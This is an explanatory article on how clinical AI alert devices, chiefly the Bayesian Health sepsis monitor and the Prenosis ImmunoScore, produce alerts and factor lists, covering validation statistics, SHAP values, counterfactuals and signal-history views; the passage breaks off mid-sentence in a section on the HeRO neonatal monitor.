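# Explaining clinical AI alerts: what clinicians and auditors of medical devices need to see

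## How a clinical alert is produced and who has to check it

A clinical alert is a message that a medical device or hospital software sends to staff when a patient's score crosses a set limit or the patient's data meet a rule. The oldest kind uses no AI, such as a bedside monitor that sounds when the pulse passes a limit set by a nurse. In newer devices, a machine-learning model trained on the records of many earlier patients turns the current patient's signals or chart entries into a score, and a high enough score triggers the alert. Manufacturers make these newer devices for sepsis, low blood pressure, seizures, irregular heart rhythms and general deterioration.

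Many clinical alerts display more than the warning. A screen may list the inputs that supposedly raised the patient's score (a factor list), show the waveform or trend that led up to the alert (a signal-history view), or give a figure for risk or confidence. These displays may not show the actual reasons for the alert, although doctors and nurses tend to assume they do, and device auditors may too. A model can compute its score in one way while the screen shows a different explanation that merely makes medical sense, and the screen may contain no sign of the difference.

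A recent and fairly well documented example is the detection of sepsis, an overwhelming reaction to infection that damages tissue and organs. *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that sepsis kills 350,000 or more US adults a year. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to detect it early. Bayesian Health, founded by one of those researchers, now sells the system as the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the device on 30 April 2026, and Bayesian Health (2026) described it as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to obtain clearance. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an add-on payment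 for it.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes a *Tracking Form for Applicants for New Technology Add-on Payments*. In its entry, the company lists TREWS as the device's previous name and states that the device predicts sepsis up to four days ahead. FDA cleared it for 24 hours, so results for TREWS need to be checked before they are applied to the cleared version.

### From chart entry to message

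The device has no sensors. It is software that reads the electronic health record, so the path of an alert begins when a person or a machine writes to that record: a nurse enters a blood pressure, the laboratory returns a white-cell count, a doctor orders a consultation. The summary of evidence that FDA (2026) published with its decision, and that the company wrote, counts 115 inputs. They take in the patient's history and other illnesses, the complaint noted on arrival in the emergency department, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures, medications and consult orders. (An order records what a clinician did, not what the patient's body did, so part of a score can rest on the staff's own suspicions.)

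Hardly any patient will have all 115 inputs up to date, because staff order tests only when they see a need. One common way for software to handle the gaps is imputation, which fills each one with an estimate, such as the last value measured or the average for all patients. The company tested how the scores and overall performance changed when it simulated different rates of missing inputs and when it shifted the inputs slightly to imitate measurement error. Its summary gives neither the results of those tests nor the rule for filling a gap. Readers of the public documents can't tell how much of a given patient's score would come from measurements and how much from estimates.

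The model then turns the inputs into a score. The summary discloses little about the cleared model beyond the words "machine learning". Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, a group that includes Bayesian Health's founder, Suchi Saria, describe TREWS more fully in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). The developers trained TREWS on five years of records from three hospitals. They fitted it to patterns over time and combinations of values, whereas an older alert would have compared each value with a fixed limit. They also corrected for chronic illnesses that a computer can misclassify as sepsis. The cleared device makes a new prediction within an hour of new data reaching the record.

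If a patient's score is above the device's alert threshold, the words "Sepsis Risk High" appear in the patient's record. Otherwise, nothing appears. The summary lists no other output, such as a score or risk category, so staff would see the same message for a patient just above the threshold as for one far above it.

Before issuing an alert, TREWS required both a high score and an indicator of organ dysfunction in the record. The developers added the second requirement because clinicians had told them they wanted to be able to verify an alert at the bedside. FDA's summary of the cleared device does not mention this requirement.

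A web application inside the record system shows more detail about the flag, including a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to it. By saying "potentially", the company avoids claiming that those factors produced the score. The public summary does not explain how the software picks the factors.

In the last step, staff evaluate the alert. On the TREWS page, a doctor could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information came in. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS issued 31,591 alerts across 469,419 encounters (an encounter is one emergency department visit or one admission). According to Henry and colleagues, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of those alerts, for 53% within an hour and for 73% within three hours.

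### What the validation study counted

For the clearance, the company ran the device on 7,732 encounters, involving 7,298 adults, at four US hospitals. A computer program first set aside the encounters that were clearly negative for sepsis, using criteria that infectious-disease physicians had written in advance. Physicians then reviewed the records of the remaining encounters to decide which had involved sepsis, and rechecked a portion of those the program had set aside. This left 233 encounters with sepsis and 7,499 without, a prevalence of about 3%. A flag counted as correct only if it came within 24 hours before or after the time the physicians identified as the onset of sepsis.

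| What is counted | Correct | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis that received a flag in time (sensitivity) | 185 | 233 | 79.4% |
| Encounters without sepsis that received no flag (specificity) | 6,715 | 7,499 | 89.5% |
| Individual flags that were correct (PPV per flag) | 221 | 1,895 | 11.7% |
| Flagged encounters that were correct (PPV per flagged encounter, by arithmetic) | 185 | 969 | 19.1% |

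Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom a device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device does not flag. In its summary, FDA prefers the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", which present the figures as agreement with the physicians' verdict. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, or the share of alerted patients who have the condition.

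The PPV here depends heavily on whether it is calculated from flags or from flagged encounters. Of the 969 flagged encounters, 185 were flagged correctly and 784 involved patients without sepsis. The device recalculates throughout a stay and can flag the same patient repeatedly, and false flags repeated more than correct ones. The 185 encounters received 221 correct flags, or 1.2 each. The other 1,674 flags fell on the 784 encounters without sepsis and, at the wrong time, on some encounters with it. If they had all fallen on the 784, the average would be 2.1 each. A nurse who has to deal with every flag needs the PPV per flag, 11.7%, while a committee that wants to know how many flagged patients had sepsis needs the PPV per encounter, about 19%.

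The count of 969 flagged encounters may still be slightly too low, because an encounter with sepsis counts as missed if its only flags fell outside the 24-hour window, even though staff saw a flag. If all 48 missed encounters had such flags, the total would be 1,017 and the PPV per flagged encounter would be 18.2%.

A PPV this low does not require a poor model. It follows from the rarity of the condition:

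PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the study's values this is (0.794 × 0.03) / (0.794 × 0.03 + 0.105 × 0.97), or about 19% per flagged encounter. Bayesian Health puts the prevalence of sepsis at 20 to 40% among patients whom a doctor already suspects of having it. At 20%, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield a PPV of about 65%. Both would probably change, since suspected patients are a sicker and more uniform group, but the PPV would still be higher than 19%.

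Papers about such models often lead with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC summarises ranking over all possible thresholds and doesn't account for prevalence, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts at the threshold a hospital uses. FDA's summary gives no AUROC for the Bayesian Health device, but the counts in the table are more useful for a product whose only output is a flag at one threshold.

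The company's announcement gives a more favorable figure, saying that physicians confirmed one case in three. This comes from the earlier research on TREWS, for which Henry and colleagues report that 38% of evaluated alerts were confirmed. The 38% should not be compared with the 11.7% because it leaves out alerts that nobody evaluated, the confirming clinicians could see the alert, and the organ-dysfunction condition had already held back some alerts that the score alone would have sent. TREWS issued about one alert for every 15 encounters, while the cleared device produced about one flag for every four in the validation study, though differences in how the two studies counted repeats may explain part of the gap.

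### A missed criterion and a clearance

The study's criteria, fixed in advance, required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity passed, with a lower end of 88.8%. Sensitivity failed, with an estimate of 79.4% and an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. Because the study had only 233 septic encounters, the device would have needed a sensitivity of roughly 85% to pass, which means flagging about 13 more of those encounters in time.

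FDA still cleared the device through the 510(k) procedure, in which the agency decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA compared it with Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 inputs to make a single prediction for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis and has ordered a blood culture for. The Bayesian Health device runs on every adult in acute care, a group in which sepsis is much rarer. According to the summary, given that difference, "the totality of device performance", including the results per flag, established equivalence.

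That reasoning holds for PPV because of the arithmetic above. It is weaker for sensitivity, the criterion the device missed, since sensitivity does not fall merely because a condition is rare. One could argue that somewhat lower sensitivity is to be expected in patients who do not yet look ill, because sepsis is harder to catch in them. The summary does not explicitly make that argument, and it omits the ImmunoScore's results, so an outside reader cannot repeat the comparison with the new device. The company does commit in the summary to a plan for monitoring performance after sale, per encounter and per flag, and for communicating the results to users.

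### Why false alerts make staff want reasons

The study found between seven and eight incorrect flags for every correct one. Staff who see this ratio every day start to dismiss alerts without looking at them, including the correct ones, which hospitals call alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023 from a sepsis model supplied by Epic, a large US vendor of health-record software. The article attributes this as much to fatigue and the burden on workflow as to failures of the model. The hospital that Henry and colleagues studied had used a rule-based sepsis alert before TREWS, and one physician called the older alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for a lactate test after the physician had ruled out sepsis.

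Better alerts may help restore clinicians' trust. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, James Leo, a physician executive at the Californian health system MemorialCare, says his clinicians get significantly fewer electronic alerts now that they use the Bayesian Health device. He thinks this is restoring their trust. However, Leo is a customer describing a product he chose, and the article doesn't give the number of alerts before and after the device was introduced.

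The other answer is to give reasons for each flag. If roughly one flag in nine is right, a doctor can neither treat every flagged patient for sepsis nor safely ignore the flags. She has to decide which ones to act on, and a flag without reasons doesn't help her do that. A list of reasons with raised lactate at the top at least gives her something to check. She may know that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which raises lactate without infection, and can then set the flag aside with some confidence.

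Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who used TREWS at one 285-bed hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. None fully understood the model, and they did not think that knowing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. Competing demands left them little time for features such as the marking of important factors. They trusted the system because they had watched it over months, colleagues had vouched for it, and validation results had been published.

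This is evidence against the idea that clinicians will refuse an alert when they cannot see how it works. Whether it extends to the cleared device is less certain. The sample was small, and the system's developers took part in the study. More importantly, TREWS at that hospital did not alert until there was organ dysfunction, so a doctor at the bedside would often find something visibly wrong and hardly needed an on-screen explanation. Bayesian Health promotes the cleared device for finding patients who "don't yet look sick". Examining such a patient may settle nothing, so the clinician has to rely much more on the factor list.

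### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of an alert is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if a clinician finds it medically sensible. An explanation can have either property without the other.

In a hypothetical case, an alert appears in a patient's record two days after surgery, with lactate, heart rate and temperature listed as the main factors. The list looks plausible, but the score rose mainly because a colleague had ordered an infectious-disease consultation half an hour earlier. The list is therefore unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show what drove the score. This does harm because the doctor takes the alert as independent support for her colleague's suspicion, when it is largely a result of that suspicion. A list headed by the consultation order would have seemed odd and rather useless to her, but it would have shown her what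 she most needed to know, that the alert added little independent evidence.

Users can misunderstand how an alert was produced even if nothing on the screen states the wrong explanation. Some of the TREWS interviewees assumed that the system checked whether each value had passed an established limit, as the old rule-based alert had done. The TREWS page listed the measurements in the model with their values and starred the most important ones. A reader who already thought the system used fixed limits could easily assume that a starred lactate value had crossed its limit.

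A factor list can also describe the score accurately without fully explaining the alert, because scoring is only one step in producing it. The list normally leaves out the threshold and may not mark which values the software filled in. In TREWS, the organ-dysfunction condition could determine when an alert went out. If a patient's score was high from midnight but that condition delayed the alert until 4 a.m., a ranking of the score's inputs would not show the reason for the delay.

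An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the alert is wrong. In the validation study, only 221 of the 1,895 flags were correct. Much of the value of a faithful explanation is that it shows how the model went wrong, so a clinician can see that the score rests on something irrelevant. An explanation chosen because it looks like sepsis will look like sepsis on every flag, so it cannot help anyone tell the correct flags from the wrong ones.

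### Who reads the explanation, and for how long

The nurse or doctor at the bedside has to decide whether the patient needs something now. In the TREWS figures, staff entered a verdict on about half of the alerts within an hour. They had other work to do in that hour, so they can have spent only a fraction of it reading the alert. Unlike everyone who reads the alert later, they can examine the patient and check the list against what they find, so a bad list does less damage at this stage.

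A hospital's safety committee asks whether the device's alerts are useful enough in that hospital to justify interrupting clinicians. No patient is waiting for the answer, so the committee can collect alerts for months and then count how many were right and how many patients the device missed. It cannot assume that the figures from the device's clearance apply, because prevalence differs between hospitals and the settings may too. Clinicians in the TREWS interviews, for example, valued being able to adjust the alert's sensitivity. The committee can also compare factor lists across many alerts. If the same laboratory test heads the list on most of the false alerts, the committee has found a likely cause, provided that the lists are faithful.

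FDA decides whether the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, for the use its maker states. *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the device's entry in FDA's public database, shows that the application arrived on 6 March 2025, nearly fourteen months before the decision. The company accounted for some of that time, since its latest filing is dated 27 April 2026, three days before the clearance. Of all these readers, FDA is the best placed to ask a manufacturer for proof that a factor list matches the model. The published summary describes testing of whether users could understand and operate the device, but no test of whether the listed factors were the ones that moved the score.

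An incident investigator starts from one patient who came to harm and asks what the device computed, what the screen showed and what the staff could have known at the time. Investigators usually have far longer than the bedside staff had, but the patient's condition has since changed, and they have to work from whatever the hospital and the manufacturer stored. A merely plausible explanation is most dangerous to them, because they can't check it against the patient's condition at the time and may end up correcting the wrong fault. If the complaint is that the device did not alert, there may be no explanation to read, since the device lists factors only when it flags a patient. Sometimes records of the alerts themselves are also missing. Henry and colleagues could not directly compare TREWS with the rule-based alert it had replaced, because they lacked records of the old alerts.

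## Lists of contributing factors

The simplest list of contributing factors comes from a points score, which adds a fixed number of points for each abnormal value and triggers an alert when the total is high enough. Suppose a hospital gives 3 points for a lactate above 2 mmol/L, 2 for a heart rate above 110 and 1 for a breathing rate above 22, and sets the alert at 5. A patient with a high lactate and a high heart rate has 5 points, and the screen shows "lactate 3, heart rate 2". This list is faithful to the model because it shows the same points that the model adds up to trigger the alert.

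Some points scores begin as a statistical model. Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, trained a logistic regression to predict sepsis in patients outside intensive care, then turned it into an integer score called STEWS. A logistic regression multiplies each input x by a weight b (its coefficient) and adds up the results. The total is the logarithm of the odds, from which the risk p follows:

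log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The formula is already a sum, so converting it to points takes little more than rounding. If the coefficients for three abnormal values were 0.62, 0.43 and 0.20, dividing each by 0.20 and rounding would give 3, 2 and 1 points, as in the example above.

Rounding discards some information, so Kotter and colleagues checked whether the points score predicted worse than the unrounded regression. At a sensitivity of 90%, both had a PPV of 0.051, meaning that about one positive result in twenty was correct, and a statistical test supported treating the two as equivalent (p = 0.004). This is good evidence that rounding didn't make predictions worse here. It doesn't establish that a points score can match a more complex model, because the regression was itself a simple sum.

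Other studies suggest that complex models do predict better, though how much better is unclear. *Construction and validation of a sepsis prediction model* reports that a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, outperformed a logistic regression in emergency patients. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) tests Prenosis's ImmunoScore, also a random forest, on the records of 6,027 patients with suspected infection. Its AUROC for sepsis was 0.82, against 0.69 for NEWS, a vital-signs points score widely used in Britain. But the ImmunoScore also uses blood tests that NEWS lacks, so the type of model doesn't explain the whole gap. Several of the paper's authors also work for Prenosis.

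The emergency-department paper presents a points chart for bedside use, based on the regression, and a separate ranking of inputs for the forest. If a hospital used the forest to send alerts but printed the regression's points beside them, it would be explaining one model with another. Display designers could miss this error because the points might still look sensible.

### Shapley values

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A tree might use heart rate only for patients whose lactate is above 2. Heart rate then can't be assigned a fixed number of points, because it matters a lot for some patients and not at all for others. When a model combines hundreds of trees, software has to work out afterwards how much each input contributed to a particular score.

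SHAP, the most common family of methods for producing these lists, uses a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a factor list, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and a starting value called the baseline.

A hypothetical model has two inputs, heart rate and lactate, and gives a typical patient a risk score of 10%, the baseline. The current patient has a high heart rate and high lactate, and her score is 60%. It would be 20% if her lactate were typical and 30% if her heart rate were typical. The list has to divide the 50 percentage points above the baseline between the two inputs, and the split depends on which input enters the calculation first.

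| Order | Heart rate adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first, then lactate | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 40 (from 20% to 60%) |
| Lactate first, then heart rate | 30 (from 30% to 60%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders, so heart rate gets 20 points and lactate gets 30, which add up to the full 50.

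For any number of inputs n, the value φ of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the patient's own values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the amount i adds to the score once the inputs in S have the patient's values. With two inputs, each fraction is ½, so heart rate gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20.

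The averaging divides joint effects by convention. In the example, heart rate alone adds 10 points and lactate alone adds 20. The other 20 points are added only when both are high, and the Shapley method gives half of them to each. This split is reasonable, but nothing in the model assigns 10 of those points to heart rate. A list can therefore be computed correctly and still contain numbers that don't correspond to any single step in the model.

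### The baseline and the sampling

To leave an input out, real software usually substitutes the values of many earlier patients in turn and averages the resulting scores, rather than inserting one typical value. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues used a version of this method called interventional SHAP when developing the ImmunoScore (*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, 2024). It draws the replacement values without regard to the patient's other measurements, which can distort the result when inputs are strongly correlated.

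The choice of earlier patients also sets the baseline. For the ImmunoScore, the baseline is the mean score of the 2,366 patients in the training data. Doctors had ordered blood cultures for all of them, and 32% had sepsis. If the developers' calibration worked as intended, the baseline should be near 32 on the score's 0-to-100 scale. "Raising risk" therefore means raising it above the level of an average patient with suspected infection, who is already fairly ill. Clinicians are more likely to compare a value with the normal range for healthy people.

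An exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Twenty-two inputs form about 4.2 million different sets, and averaging each over 2,366 training patients would mean computing roughly ten billion scores for a single list. Software therefore estimates each input's contribution by sampling. Each round usually picks a random order of the inputs and a random training patient. The program copies the current patient's values into the training patient's record for every input that comes before the input of interest in that order. It then copies the value for the input of interest and records how much the score changes. The estimate is the average change over all rounds.

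The ImmunoScore estimates each input's effect by averaging over 100 rounds. The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so if an input's effect had a standard deviation of 10 points from round to round, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1 point. An error of that size hardly matters for a factor worth 15 points, but it could change whether the screen lists a factor worth half a point as raising or lowering the risk.

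Prenosis also fixed the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so rerunning the software on the same data produces the same list. This is convenient for auditors, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, because each run repeats the same sampling error.

### The ImmunoScore screen

The FDA authorised the ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024 (FDA, 2024). The agency's decision summary, which the medical-software consultancy Innolitics has republished, explains the factor list in much more detail than the public summary of the Bayesian Health device.

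Clinicians order the ImmunoScore's one-time prediction much as they order a laboratory test, and FDA did not authorise the device as a continuous monitoring or alert system. Its screen is therefore not strictly an alert display, but software can compute a list of contributing factors for an alert in the same way. Watson and colleagues point out that the device returns a result whether the risk is high or low. An investigator looking into a missed case of sepsis could therefore examine the factor list for a low score.

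The 22 inputs are age, six vital signs and fifteen blood tests. Twelve of them must be present, or the device gives no score. The software averages the probabilities produced by the 1,000 trees in the random forest, then adjusts the average to give a score and one of four risk bands. It then estimates a SHAP value for every input. Red bars mark inputs that raised the score, green bars mark those that lowered it, and longer bars mean larger contributions.

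FDA's summary includes a sample screen with a score of 92:

| Heading on the screen | Inputs and values |
|---|---|
| Increasing risk | Breathing rate 63 per minute; systolic blood pressure 77 mm Hg; procalcitonin 5.47 ng/ml; sodium 150 mmol/L; temperature 39.92 °C; C-reactive protein 216.77 mg/L; chloride 117 mmol/L |
| Decreasing risk | Platelets 423 × 10⁹/L; creatinine 0.85 mg/dl; age 56; white cells 11.5 × 10⁹/L |
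| Unavailable | Albumin |

(Procalcitonin and C-reactive protein are blood markers that rise with infection or inflammation.)

The chart shows only 12 of the model's 22 inputs. The ten it omits include heart rate and lactate. The visible bars will not add up to the distance between the baseline and 92 unless all ten contributed nothing.

"Unavailable" is also easy to misread. When albumin is missing, the software estimates it from the patient's other values and passes the estimate to the model, so albumin still affects the score. In a test on 305 patients with complete data, Prenosis replaced all ten optional inputs with estimates. The risk band stayed the same for 222 patients, fell for 76 and rose for 7. Real patients seldom lack so many tests, but a list with several unavailable entries may accompany a score that is too low.

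### A high white cell count that lowers the score

The white cell entry looks like a mistake because the screen lists the patient's count of 11.5 as lowering the risk of sepsis, and clinicians learn to read a raised count as a sign of infection. Many laboratories put the upper limit of normal at about 11. The screen marks the count with a plus sign, which probably means "abnormal" rather than "high", since the same sign appears beside a dangerously low systolic pressure of 77.

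The entry may still describe the model correctly, and the baseline is one possible reason. Age is in the same group, and although 56 is not especially young, the training patients were 64 on average, so it could well pull the score down. A count of 11.5 may also be unremarkable among patients who all had a suspected infection. The effect of the white cell count may also depend on the other inputs. Among training patients with equally high procalcitonin, those with a slightly raised count may have had sepsis less often than those with a very high or very low one.

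A listed factor's contribution may also be tiny. When Prenosis added up the sizes of the SHAP values across its validation patients, procalcitonin had the largest total, 26.8, and white cell count the smallest, 2.6. With roughly 700 patients, that averages about 4 points out of 100 per patient for procalcitonin and less than half a point for white cell count. With only 100 sampling rounds, even the direction of such a small effect could be due to chance. A doctor who sees the length of the bar can judge whether the factor is worth considering. If a hospital's record system reproduced only the headings and names, a factor that contributed a fraction of a point would look as important as one that contributed ten.

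FDA's summary states that the factors explain the calculation and are "not intended to indicate the clinical or biological significance of the parameter". For example, doctors treat lactate as an important sign in sepsis, but Bhargava and colleagues ranked it 16th of the 22 inputs in the validation data and 12th in the training data. A low rank is no reason for a doctor to ignore a high lactate. Other inputs may carry much of the same information, and lactate is optional, so the model uses only an estimate for some patients.

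Prenosis tested the list itself by adding small random errors to each patient's measurements 200 times, within the limits expected of laboratory equipment or reported in the literature, and comparing the resulting SHAP values. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the ten most influential inputs scored above 0.90 and all others except temperature above 0.75. The summary concludes that the values are "adequately reproducible and correct". The test supports the claim that they are reproducible but can't establish that they are correct, because a list that contained the same error every time would also pass.

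### Counterfactuals and anchors

Unlike a factor list, counterfactuals and anchors take the alert threshold into account.

A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different result, such as "no alert if lactate were below 2". To find one, software searches for the values closest to the patient's real ones that would not trigger the alert. An anchor is a short rule that almost always leads to the same result, whatever the other inputs are. To find one, software holds one condition fixed, such as "lactate above 2", fills in the other inputs with values from other patients, and measures how often the alert still appears. It adds conditions until the alert appears in a set share of cases, often 95%.

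The two-input example shows how these differ from a Shapley list. The scores are again 10% when neither input is high, 20% when only heart rate is high, 30% when only lactate is high, and 60% when both are high.

| Explanation of the 60% score | Alert threshold 25% | Alert threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley list | Heart rate +20, lactate +30 | Heart rate +20, lactate +30 |
| Counterfactual | No alert if lactate were normal | No alert if lactate were normal, or if heart rate were |
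| Anchor | Lactate is high | Lactate and heart rate are both high |

At the 25% threshold, lactate alone is enough to trigger an alert, and bringing the heart rate back to normal would leave the score at 30%, still above the threshold. At the 50% threshold, an alert requires both lactate and heart rate. The Shapley list is the same at both thresholds, so it can't show a nurse which change would have prevented the alert.

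Counterfactuals are also easy to verify. An auditor with access to the model can enter a lactate of 1.9 and see whether the alert disappears. But "no alert if lactate were below 2" sounds like advice to lower the lactate, and treatment might do that and silence the alert while the infection continued. The counterfactual describes only how the software would respond to a different number, and the patient may respond differently. In a real patient, lactate would seldom change without other inputs changing too.

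An alert usually has more than one counterfactual. Which one is closest can depend on how the developers weigh a change of 1 mmol/L in lactate against a change of 10 beats per minute in heart rate. Without constraints, the search may return impossible changes, such as a lower age for the patient.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, gave 15 German clinicians, mostly cardiologists, three explanations of the same prediction from a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Six were unclear about the counterfactuals or misunderstood them, for instance by reading separate scenarios as steps to follow in sequence. Six also described the counterfactuals as helpful for choosing treatment, although the researchers caution that these were hypothetical scenarios and had not been clinically validated as treatment recommendations. The sample is small and the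 prototype was not in use, but the wording of a counterfactual makes it easy to misread in this way.

Anchors mislead in another way. "Lactate above 2" is sufficient for the alert, but a reader may think it is also necessary and assume that the model would rate any patient with a normal lactate as low-risk. In a model with more inputs, low blood pressure might trigger the alert without any rise in lactate. Even Haas and colleagues describe anchors as conditions that "must be met" for a prediction, which is closer to the mistaken reading. An anchor also omits any factor that isn't needed to trigger the alert. At the 25% threshold in the example, it leaves out heart rate, although the fast pulse doubles the score from 30% to 60%.

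The number in an anchor can also mislead. Software commonly divides each input into ranges before it searches for a rule, so a cut-off of 2 may come from that division rather than from a limit that the model uses or a medical guideline recommends. Four of the clinicians in the heart-failure study were unsure where the anchor's cut-offs came from.

### Interactions, causes and timing

A factor list in the Shapley form can't show how its factors combine. Suppose a second model always adds 20 points for a high heart rate and 30 for a high lactate, whatever else is true of the patient. For a patient with both, its list would match the one in the original example, "heart rate +20, lactate +30", with the same baseline of 10% and the same score of 60%. But if the lactate returned to normal, the second model's score would fall to 30%, while the original model's would fall to 20%. With a threshold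 of 25%, the second device would keep alerting and the original would stop. Clinicians couldn't tell from the list alone which device they were using.

A contribution to the score also does not identify a cause of illness. A lactate of 5 makes the same contribution whether sepsis or a seizure raised it, provided that the other inputs are the same. Treatment can also hide a cause. If paracetamol has brought down a septic patient's fever, the list may correctly show temperature as lowering the risk score, but this is a poor reason to feel reassured because paracetamol does not treat the sepsis.

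Most lists also reduce the patient's recent history to one value per input. According to Bhargava and colleagues, the ImmunoScore uses the highest temperature, heart rate and breathing rate from the previous six hours, and the lowest blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the same period. For blood tests, it uses the most recent result from the previous 24 hours. The values on one screen can therefore come from quite different times. In FDA's sample, the white cells and platelets date from 11:48, sodium from 15:04, the breathing rate from 18:33, and the temperature and blood pressure from 22:47.

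The ImmunoScore prints these collection times, so an attentive reader can see that the breathing rate of 63 is more than four hours old, but not how the rate changed afterwards. If the rate soon dropped to 18, the list would still show 63, as it would for a patient who had been breathing that fast all evening. A cardiologist whom Haas and colleagues interviewed raised the same problem with the heart-failure list, saying that for several blood values the trajectory matters more than any single result.

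## Signal-history views: waveforms, trends and stored recordings

Many devices offer a signal-history view, which shows a patient's measurements over time as a chart or as the raw signal. Clinicians can use it to see what happened instead of relying on software's list of reasons. For the patient in FDA's sample, a chart of the whole evening would have shown whether they were still breathing 63 times a minute at 22:47.

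Signal-history views differ greatly in how much they let a reader check. A strip of heartbeats is evidence about the patient. A line tracing the risk score through the day looks similar on screen, but it shows only the model's output, updated every few minutes.

| View | Example | What it shows | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored recording | Heartbeats saved by an implanted defibrillator | The evidence | Whether the event happened |
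| Trend of the score | A line of hourly sepsis risk | Only the output over time | Whether the score is rising or falling |
| Trends of component signals | Breathing, heart sounds and activity, each on its own chart | The evidence, in summary | Which measurements changed, and when |
| Marked or matched signal | Colour over part of an ECG, or a similar past case beside it | Part of the model's use of the evidence | Which stretch of signal, or which past case, the software ties to the result |

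### Recordings that can overturn an alert

An implanted defibrillator senses the heart's electrical activity through a wire inside the heart. When beats come faster than a programmed limit for long enough, the device classifies the rhythm and may deliver a shock. It also stores an electrogram, a recording of that electrical activity, for the period around the detection. Smaller implanted heart monitors can't deliver a shock, but they also store recordings of pauses and irregular rhythms. Clinic staff read the recordings afterwards and decide whether the device was right.

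A stored recording can make it easy to see when a defibrillator has counted each heartbeat twice, a common error. Each heartbeat produces a large deflection as the main chambers contract and a smaller one, the T wave, as they recover. If the device counts both, it registers 90 beats a minute as 180 and may report a dangerous rhythm. Many defibrillators print a row of markers along the electrogram, one for every beat they counted. A trained reader sees two markers for each heartbeat and rejects the detection.

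The markers make this display unusually informative because they show how the device interpreted the evidence in the trace. They can do this because detection rests largely on counting beats and measuring the gaps between them, which a person can repeat by eye. A neural network that analyzes the same trace has no equivalent markers to print.

Stored recordings mostly help with false alerts. If the device fails to detect an episode, it usually saves nothing. (How long hospitals keep the traces that do exist matters too.)

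Staff can check seizure alerts in a similar way, but it is harder. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The US company Ceribell sells a headband that records EEG at the bedside, with software that estimates how much of the last few minutes a patient has spent in seizure. Staff can look at the raw EEG as well as the estimate, but a nurse on a night shift may not be able to tell whether the two agree.

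*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how hard this is. Eight medical professionals who were not EEG experts sorted 100 short recordings into six categories, one of which was seizure. After basic training and without software help, they got 47% right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The researchers had picked recordings on which experts largely agreed, so ordinary ones would probably have been harder. In the full collection, labelled by 124 experts and trained annotators, two raters chose the same category only 52% of the time.

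A hospital that relies on raw EEG as a safeguard therefore needs a specialist available to read it, perhaps remotely. Even then, the specialist checks only whether the patient had a seizure, not why the software raised the alert. Suppose the software reacts to electrical noise from a clenched jaw while the patient is also having a seizure. The specialist correctly confirms the alert and has no reason to suspect that the software will also raise one when the next patient grinds his teeth.

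### HeRO and the trial of a displayed score

The HeRO monitor, made by the US company Medical Predictive Science Corporation, estimates the risk of sepsis in very premature babies from their heartbeats. Early sepsis often makes a baby's heart rhythm unusually steady, apart from brief slowings.

The usual heart-rate figure doesn't show changes in beat-to-beat variation. In an invented example, beats that come 360, 390, 365 and 385 milliseconds apart average 375 milliseconds, or 160 beats a minute. Beats that come 374, 376, 375 and 375 milliseconds apart also average 160 a minute, with hardly any variation. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* reports that babies in HeRO's trial showed almost no change in mean heart rate near the diagnosis of sepsis, from 159 to 160, while their mean HeRO score rose visibly.

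Measuring variability alone would not solve the problem, because the slowings disguise the monotony. Nine gaps of 375 milliseconds and one of 500 have a standard deviation of 37.5, against 12.7 for the four varied beats above. One slow beat makes a monotonous rhythm look healthier than a healthy one. HeRO therefore combines three measures:

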